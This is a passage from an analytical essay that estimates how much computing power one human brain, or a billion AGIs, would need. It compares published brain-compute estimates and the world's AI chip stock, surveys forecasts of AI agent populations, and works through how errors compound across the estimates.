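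So 10^15 FLOP/s is far more than the minimum for what V3 does well, such as translation, explanation and ordinary programming. This fits Carlsmith and Byrnes's view that a computer needn't copy neurons to do a brain's work. But V3 can't do everything a person can, and it doesn't change its parameters as it works, so nobody can infer from this calculation how much computing power an AGI would need.

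V3 is also relevant to the disagreement between Byrnes and Cannell about memory. At one byte per parameter, it takes up 671 gigabytes, which would require 28 RTX 4090 cards or five H200 chips. That is far more than Byrnes's single gaming card but far less than the hundreds of chips needed to store every synapse. Operators run many conversations through the same stored parameters, much as Cannell proposed for copies of a brain. But each conversation also needs its own record of what came before, which the others can't share. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI chips, reports that long conversations fill the chips' fast memory, so operators have to move some of these records to ordinary memory or disks.

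FLOP/s alone is therefore a poor measure of how many agents a chip can run. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) compares chips by their memory and their links to other chips as well as their arithmetic. Li calculates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

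### The world has about 50 million brain-equivalents

Epoch AI adds up the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's (*AI Chip Sales*). An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision and twice that at 8-bit. One H100-equivalent is therefore roughly one brain-equivalent, or two if Carlsmith is right that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough.

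Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of these were running if chips take three months to install, or about 12 million if they take six.

According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The last quarter of 2025 added about 4 million H100-equivalents. At that growth rate, chipmakers would sell another 29 million in 2026, bringing the total sold to about 50 million, with perhaps 40 million of them running. One later figure fits this projection. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives 2 million H100-equivalents for Broadcom's third-quarter shipments of TPUs, the chips Google designs. That is a quarter of the 8 million projected for the whole industry that quarter, and Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI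 computing at the end of 2025.

The total could easily be off by half. Epoch AI's ranges for most chips extend about 1.5-fold in either direction, it tracks only the five largest designers, and it doesn't subtract chips that have gone out of use. Real programs also run well below a chip's peak speed.

Fifty million brain-equivalents is about six for every thousand people alive. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI (now SpaceXAI) together used about 6 million of them at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's central estimates. The rest ran everything from smaller companies' models to the systems that choose social media posts and advertisements. At full speed, OpenAI's chips alone could have performed a lifetime's computation in about ten minutes.

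### The sum for a billion brains

A billion human brains, at Carlsmith's central guess for each, would take:

10^9 × 10^15 = 10^24 FLOP/s

This is about a billion H100s, which would get through one lifetime's computation every second.

Epoch AI estimates that a data centre Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, cost $35 billion and can draw 1.1 gigawatts. To give an idea of the cost, the table scales these figures up for three estimates of the computing power one brain needs.

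| FLOP/s per brain | H100s for a billion brains | Cost | Electricity | Brains that 50 million H100s could match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10 million | $0.5 trillion | 16 gigawatts | 5 billion |
| 10^15 | 1 billion | $50 trillion | 1.6 terawatts | 50 million |
| 10^17 | 100 billion | $5,000 trillion | 160 terawatts | 500,000 |

The rows of this table are the two ends and the middle of Carlsmith's mechanistic range. At the low end, the chips running at the end of 2025 were already more than enough for a billion brains. At the high end, a billion brains would use about 45 times as much electricity as the world now generates. Any claim about whether the world has the hardware for a billion AGIs therefore depends mostly on which of these estimates it assumes.

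The middle row would require 20 times the chips sold so far. If the total kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would reach that level in a little over three years, but the extra machines would cost more than $20 trillion, even if chips kept getting about 30% more cost-effective each year. Epoch AI puts spending on AI chips and data centres in 2026 at close to $1 trillion a year. It doubts that the growth in leading companies' computing can last much longer unless AI itself speeds up the economy dramatically.

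### How many could run at once?

Recent estimates of the AI population start from existing models instead of brains. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, begin with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory inside AI chips, because its supply limits how many chips companies can make. They use projected shipments from 2025 to 2027 to estimate how many chips could be made and how many agents those chips could run. They arrive at tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable current models, or billions using cheaper ones. Such a workforce could easily work more hours than all the knowledge workers in the United States. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives the upper bound as nearly 2 billion.

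At the growth rate above, chipmakers would sell roughly 110 million H100-equivalents in those three years. Li and Bye's range for the best models is therefore about one agent per H100, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate for V3 was 135 fast streams of text per chip. Larger models, the memory each agent needs and time spent waiting for data could explain the difference.

Carlsmith's figure would also imply one agent per chip if an agent were equivalent to a brain. The match is a coincidence, because an agent isn't an AGI, and Li and Bye's result would change if developers released a larger or more efficient model, even though the brain would stay the same.

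Other forecasts reach comparable numbers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. At the current pace, the world will pass that level during 2027. The forecast bases the computing needed for research agents on how fast chips can read their memory instead of how fast they calculate. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI alone could run tens of millions of digital workers, but only on a narrow set of tasks. The savings on those tasks could be large. An hour of debugging might cost $50 to $100 with a software engineer, and $1 to $10 with GPT-5 if it could do the same job.

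The world's AI chips are already in use. Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. The first AGI would have to compete for chips with products that already make money, so its developers might start with far fewer copies than the world's chips could run.

### Ten thousand agents and the civilization threshold

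On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow could "blow up", reaching infinite speed. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find a computer-checked proof that it can, under a smooth outside force. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 years of work for a person who works 2,000 hours a year.

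OpenAI hasn't said how much computing the agents used. If each had run a model the size of V3 and written 100 tokens a second, the 10,000 agents together would have performed about 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, the equivalent of about 74 brains. With a model a hundred times larger, the total would still be only about 7,400 brains.

A firmer upper limit comes from supposing that OpenAI had given the project every chip it was using at the end of 2025. Each agent would then have had about 1.7 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Dettmers's estimate for a brain was 10^21 FLOP/s, and 10,000 minds of that size would need about 200 times the combined peak speed of all the AI chips in the world. Research mathematics at the highest level evidently takes far less computing than Dettmers's estimate. He could still be right about how much computing it takes to copy neurons by his method, and the agents' success at mathematics doesn't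 show how much is needed for everything else a brain does.

Mahoney argued that a machine could improve itself without outside help only if it had the intelligence of all seven billion people. Ten thousand agents, one for every 700,000 of those people, solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, but they had outside help. People had written down the equations in the nineteenth century, made the question precise, and developed the mathematics that the model learned from in training. People at OpenAI built the system and supplied the chips.

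People may also have contributed more directly. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, two people with a good idea did part of the work credited to the 10,000 agents. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, made with a great deal of AI help, that blow-up can happen with no outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao describes the proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (November 2026).

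Mathematics also suits large teams of agents unusually well. A computer can check each step of a formal proof, so thousands of agents can try different approaches and discard the ones that fail. Improving an AI system is slower, because many ideas have to be tested in training experiments, which need chips that the agents can't make.

More direct evidence about self-improvement comes from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) estimates that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. Mainly for this reason, the group now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

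If the estimate is right, AI can help improve AI long before it matches a civilization. That would refute a strong reading of Mahoney's threshold, in which machines contribute nothing until they reach it. Mahoney himself could accept the result, since he thought civilization was already improving itself and that computers were part of it. A laboratory where people and AI systems work together still depends on the rest of the economy, including chips from Taiwan and electricity from the public grid. Nobody has yet seen AI research continue at the same pace without people, and only that would show how large a machine workforce must be to manage alone.

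### What current systems still lack

The AI models that score highest on benchmarks are not dependable employees. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November 2026 test in which six models attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest scores on its combined benchmark index of general ability. One employer's tasks are a small sample, but they are ordinary intellectual work, which AGI by definition must be able to do.

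The older networks in Carlsmith's report did poorly on unfamiliar kinds of picture. If current models share this weakness, a lack of computing power is unlikely to be the reason. Carlsmith's middle estimate allows 100 times as much computation for a network that recognises images as well as a person in every respect, which is still only 10^12 FLOP/s, a thousandth of what one H100 can do. But the human visual system does much more than recognise images, so matching all of it could take far more computation.

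Models also need far more text than a person does. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. A person who took in three or four words every second, day and night for 32 years, would reach about 3.5 billion words, roughly 3,000 times fewer. Measured in bits, though, the person takes in more. Cannell estimated a lifetime of experience at 10^15 bits, mostly images, while 11 trillion words compress to less than a tenth of that. But years of seeing rooms and streets don't teach anyone chemistry, which a student can learn from a few books.

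This matters for the compute needed to run an AGI as well as to train it, because the sum for V3 includes no computation for learning on the job. An AGI could need far more hardware than today's models if such learning takes a much larger network, as Cannell believes, but it might need no more if a better algorithm is enough. Existing models don't show which is true, because none learns as efficiently as a person.

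Robots are further behind. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, ask what would happen if robots became able to do most manual tasks, which they treat as a hypothetical for the next few years. AGI covers only intellectual work, so it doesn't require a robot body, but replacing all human labour would require robots, because billions of people work with their hands. A developer can quickly copy software onto a million chips, but factories have to build each robot, so even with a billion brain-equivalents of computing, people would still do much of the world's work until factories had built enough robots.

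## Why the estimates differ by so many orders of magnitude

AI Impacts (2015) collected published estimates for one human brain that range from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s, a spread of 16 orders of magnitude. Uncertainty about the number of synapses and how often neurons fire accounts for about two of those orders. Most of the rest comes from how much of the brain's machinery each estimate includes, and the gap grows further when the estimates are meant to answer different questions.

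The table below lists the main estimates, several of which appear in an appendix to the Future of Humanity Institute roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle based his estimate on the energy that nerve impulses use. The philosopher Paul Thagard suggested that the brain's computing elements might be its protein molecules, of which there are perhaps 10^17. The physicist Jack Tuszynski counted switching in microtubules, tiny tubes inside each cell, at about a billion times a second.

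| Source and year | What it estimates | Figure | Unit | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rates* | | | | |
| Moravec, 1988 and 1998 | One brain | 10^13, then 10^14 | Instructions per second | Retina, scaled up |
| Merkle, 1989 | One brain | 2 × 10^15 | Operations per second | Energy used by impulses |
| Bostrom, 1998 | One brain | 10^17 | Operations per second | Synapses × firing rate × bits |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | One brain | 2 × 10^16 | Calculations per second | Connections × firing rate |
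| Thagard, 2002 | One brain | 10^23 | FLOP/s | Protein molecules |
| Tuszynski, 2006 | One brain | 10^28 | FLOP/s | Microtubule switching |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Emulating one brain | 10^15 to 10^43 | FLOP/s | Parts × updates, by level of detail |
| Mahoney, 2008 | One brain | 10^16 | Operations per second | Synapses × 10 updates a second |
| Mahoney, 2008 | The work of 7 billion people | 7 × 10^25 | Operations per second | 10^16 for each person |
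| Dettmers, 2015 | One brain | 10^21 | FLOP/s | A neural network in every neuron |
| AI Impacts, 2015 | Communication in one brain | 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 | TEPS | Synapses × firing rate |
| AI Impacts, 2015 | One brain | 0.9 to 33.7 × 10^16 | FLOP/s | TEPS × supercomputers' FLOP/s per TEPS |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Enough to match one brain | 10^13 to 10^17 | FLOP/s | Signals between cells |
| Byrnes, 2023 | Upper bound for AGI | 10^14 | FLOP/s | Synaptic events × 1 FLOP |
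| Cannell, replying to Byrnes | Brain-sized network on graphics chips | 10^17 | FLOP/s | Every possible connection, 100 times a second |
| *Totals* | | | | |
| Cotra, 2020 | Training, lifetime anchor | 10^24; 10^28 after adjustments | FLOP | One brain for 32 years |
| Cannell, 2022 | One human lifetime | 10^25 | Operations | Computing rate × time |
| Cotra, 2020 | Training, neural network anchors | 10^31 to 10^38 | FLOP | Scaling law for a brain-sized network |
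| Cotra, 2020 | Training, genome anchor | 3 × 10^33 | FLOP | As many parameters as the genome has bytes |
| Cotra, 2020 | Training, evolution anchor | 10^41 | FLOP | All animal nervous systems |
| Davidson, 2023 | Training AI to do all cognitive tasks | 10^36 | Effective FLOP | Mostly Cotra's anchors |
| Crox, 2025 | Training AI to do all cognitive tasks | 2 × 10^32 | Effective FLOP | Extrapolation from the AI of 2024 |
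| *Money* | | | | |
| AI Impacts, at 2014 prices | Matching one brain's communication | $4,700 to $170,000 an hour | Dollars per hour | TEPS × price |
| Mahoney, 2013 | Automating all human labour | $10^15 | Dollars | Billions of brains and their knowledge |
| Byrnes, 2021 | Training, at least a 25% chance | Under $10 million | Dollars | One lifetime, new algorithm |

Comparisons make sense only within a group. One brain-equivalent takes 32 years to perform the 10^24 FLOP that a billion brain-equivalents perform every second. Dollar figures can mislead in the same way. At AI Impacts' hourly prices, matching one brain's communication for a year would have cost between $41 million and $1.5 billion, while Mahoney's total works out to a one-time $143,000 per brain.

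### The spread, factor by factor

| Factor | Range | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in one brain | 10^14 to 10^15 | 1 |
| Average impulses per second | 0.1 to 1 | 1 |
| FLOP per synaptic event | 1 to 100 | 2 |
| Efficiency of the software | Up to 50,000-fold | Nearly 5 |
| Level of detail, by the roadmap workshop's poll | 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s | 7 |
| Level of detail, all levels in the roadmap | 10^15 to 10^43 FLOP/s | 28 |
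| Number of brains | 1 to 7 billion | Nearly 10 |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some differences twice. An allowance of 100 FLOP per synaptic event, for instance, already includes compute for some extra detail.

Better counts and recordings could narrow only the first two rows. Allowing two orders of magnitude for them is generous, since AI Impacts' range for the number of synapses is less than twofold. Sandberg and Bostrom put a mouse's synapses at 0.1% of a person's, a difference of three orders of magnitude. Yet by their printed figures, simulating a mouse's brain with electrical compartments would take ten times as much computing as simulating a human brain with spiking neurons.

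Biology accounts for more of the gap when an estimate uses firing rates that later evidence contradicts. Dettmers's figure is about 15 million times the count of synaptic events based on AI Impacts' numbers, or just over seven orders of magnitude. His synapse count contributes half an order. His 200 steps per second contribute 2.8, which counts as a biological difference because he thought most neurons fire 50 to 1,000 times a second. The other 3.8 come from multiplying by factors for dendritic branches and time steps. So nearly half of this gap is biological, but most of that half comes from an error since revealed by evidence on the brain's energy budget, rather than from something neuroscientists still need to measure.

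Adding detail greatly increases the computation needed to simulate even one neuron. The Hodgkin–Huxley model takes about 90 times as much arithmetic as Izhikevich's simpler model. By Izhikevich's count, which the roadmap includes, the simpler model can reproduce 21 features of real neurons' firing and the Hodgkin–Huxley model 19, although only the Hodgkin–Huxley model represents the physics of the membrane. Both models treat the neuron as a single point. Dividing it into compartments increases the computation by another three or four orders of magnitude.

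If a model includes proteins, even the number of parts becomes uncertain. Dettmers estimates that each cell contains about 10 billion proteins. That gives nearly 10^21 proteins across the brain's neurons, almost 10,000 times Thagard's number.

More data may not be enough to show which details matter. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the usual methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502, an old microprocessor. Although they could record and change anything in it, they couldn't recover a meaningful description of how the chip processes information. Stephen Larson, who works on simulating the roundworm *C. elegans*, told Carlsmith that with so much unknown, researchers should start from the most conservative estimate of the computing needed. That approach gives a far higher figure than starting from the simplest model that has had some success,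 even with the same measurements.

Sandberg later built this doubt into a forecasting model for the Future of Humanity Institute. The model draws the necessary level of detail from a distribution centred on detailed electrical simulation, with a variance of one level. Moving one level up or down from there changes the computing required by three or four orders of magnitude. The model also draws the project's budget at random, between $1 million and $1 billion, so being wrong by one level matters at least as much as the difference between the smallest and largest budgets.

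Software can change an estimate by several orders of magnitude without changing what the model represents. Byrnes's recount reduced the computation in Dettmers's estimate by a factor of 50,000, mainly by removing repeated and idle work. In the discussion of *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Cannell and Byrnes both started from 10^14 synaptic events per second, but their estimates differed a thousandfold because Cannell allowed for the way graphics chips handle a sparse network. Moravec adds that a general-purpose computer may need at least ten times the resources of a machine built for one task.

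### Different questions about the same brain

Moravec's rating of the brain depends on whether a person is imitating a computer or a computer is imitating a person. He estimates that a person doing general-purpose calculation manages less than a millionth of a MIPS, or under one instruction per second, while a computer needs 10^14 instructions per second to imitate a person. These two ratings of the same brain differ by 14 orders of magnitude. His figures for Deep Blue differ less, at 3 million MIPS for chess and 1,000 MIPS for general computing.

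Estimates of the brain's memory vary for a similar reason. The roadmap's appendix lists about 10^9 bits from Landauer, who measured how much people learn and remember, and 10^20 bits from John von Neumann, who imagined storing every nerve impulse of a lifetime. Landauer and von Neumann were estimating different things, so better measurements of the brain wouldn't bring their figures together.

The training estimates run from 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP, and the human brain's speed explains very little of that range. Cotra's evolution anchor doesn't use a figure for the human brain. The main disagreement is about how much experience a learner needs. Byrnes notes in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that the ratio of training compute to running compute is about seven orders of magnitude lower for brains than for today's approach to AI. The gap between Cotra's unadjusted figure for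 a lifetime and her short-horizon anchor is the same size.

### From 10^15 to 10^13, 10^21 and 10^24

A single calculation can reach most of the well-known figures. It starts at one brain-equivalent, using inputs from within Carlsmith's ranges:

10^14 synapses × 1 impulse per second × 10 FLOP per synaptic event = 10^15 FLOP/s

| Change | Factor | Result (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| *Downwards from 10^15* | | |
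| Neurons fire 0.1 times a second | ÷ 10 | 10^14 |
| Each synaptic event takes 1 FLOP | ÷ 10 | 10^13 |
| *Upwards from 10^15* | | |
| The program updates every synapse each millisecond | × 1,000 | 10^18 |
| Each update solves equations for an electrical compartment, at 1,000 FLOP | × 100 | 10^20 |
| The brain has 10^15 synapses | × 10 | 10^21 |
| *From one brain to many, starting again at 10^15* | | |
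| A billion brains | × 10^9 | 10^24 |

Only one of the six orders of magnitude between 10^15 and 10^21 FLOP/s depends on a measurement of the brain. Three come from recalculating synapses that are mostly idle, and two from the equations used to model each synapse. The last row involves no neuroscience. It multiplies the figure for one brain by a billion, so any error in that figure carries over. A billion brains would take 10^22 FLOP/s if each needed 10^13, and 10^30 if each needed 10^21.

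### How errors combine

All of these estimates multiply uncertain numbers, so the errors in those numbers add on a logarithmic scale. A factor that is twice its true value raises the answer by 0.3 orders of magnitude, and one that is half its true value lowers it by the same amount. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel.

Suppose an estimate has five factors, and each is wrong by a factor of two, with equal chances of being too high or too low. There are 32 possible combinations. In 20 of them the answer is off by only a factor of two, in 10 it is off by a factor of eight, and in 2 it is off by the full 32. The typical error, taken as the root mean square on the logarithmic scale, is:

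√5 × log10(2) ≈ 0.67 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 4.7

Carlsmith's mechanistic range shrinks in the same way. His inputs are uncertain by half an order of magnitude either way for synapses, half for firing rates and one for FLOP per event. If all three err in the same direction, the estimate shifts by two orders of magnitude. If they are independent, the combined uncertainty is √(0.5² + 0.5² + 1²), or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, which gives a range of roughly 6 × 10^13 to 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

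This cancellation fails when one factor is much more uncertain than the others. The workshop's poll on the level of detail spans 3.5 orders of magnitude in either direction. Adding half an order of uncertainty each for synapses and firing rates raises the total only to 3.57, so measuring both perfectly would barely narrow the estimate.

Small errors can't make up for one very large one. The roadmap's appendix credits Seitz with an estimate that assumes 50 to 200 billion neurons, 20,000 synapses per neuron and 40 impulses per second, but gives a result of 2 × 10^12 synaptic operations per second. This equals 50 billion times 40, so the number of synapses per neuron seems to have been left out. Including it gives 4 × 10^16 operations per second, even with the low neuron count.

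A bias that many estimates share is harder to notice because the estimates still agree with each other. Bostrom assumed 100 impulses per second and Kurzweil 200, and the appendix lists two more estimates, from Dix and Malickas, with rates of 100 or more. All four results lie between 10^15 and 10^18. If neurons average one impulse per second or less, all four results and their average are at least a hundred times too high.

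### Enough computing and the least computing

Every calculation that starts from a brain or from evolution relies on the fact that a physical system with limited resources produced human intelligence. If a computer can reproduce what that system did, some finite amount of computation is enough, but another method might need far less. Carlsmith notes that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than to show that it is required. His best guess of 10^15 FLOP/s is for one type of brain model, and he avoids giving similar odds for the minimum because that would require answering further questions.

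Dettmers's lower bound holds only under his model of the brain. Even repeated failures to build AGI with less computing power wouldn't show that AGI needs 10^21 FLOP/s, since the builders might have the wrong software.

There may be no single minimum amount of computing. A program that stored the right response to every possible input would need hardly any arithmetic, though its memory would be impossibly large. Carlsmith excludes such cases by assuming that memory is adequate but not absurdly abundant. He also points to a framework from AI Impacts that plots the combinations of hardware and software that perform equally well. Better software allows the same performance on cheaper hardware, so the least computing needed depends on what programmers know.

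Two estimates of how much computing power is enough for AGI can both be right even if one is ten million times the other, because if 10^14 FLOP/s is enough, so is 10^21. Averaging them doesn't give a better estimate. The lower figure is more useful if it is correct, but more likely to be wrong, because it depends on more of the brain's machinery being irrelevant.
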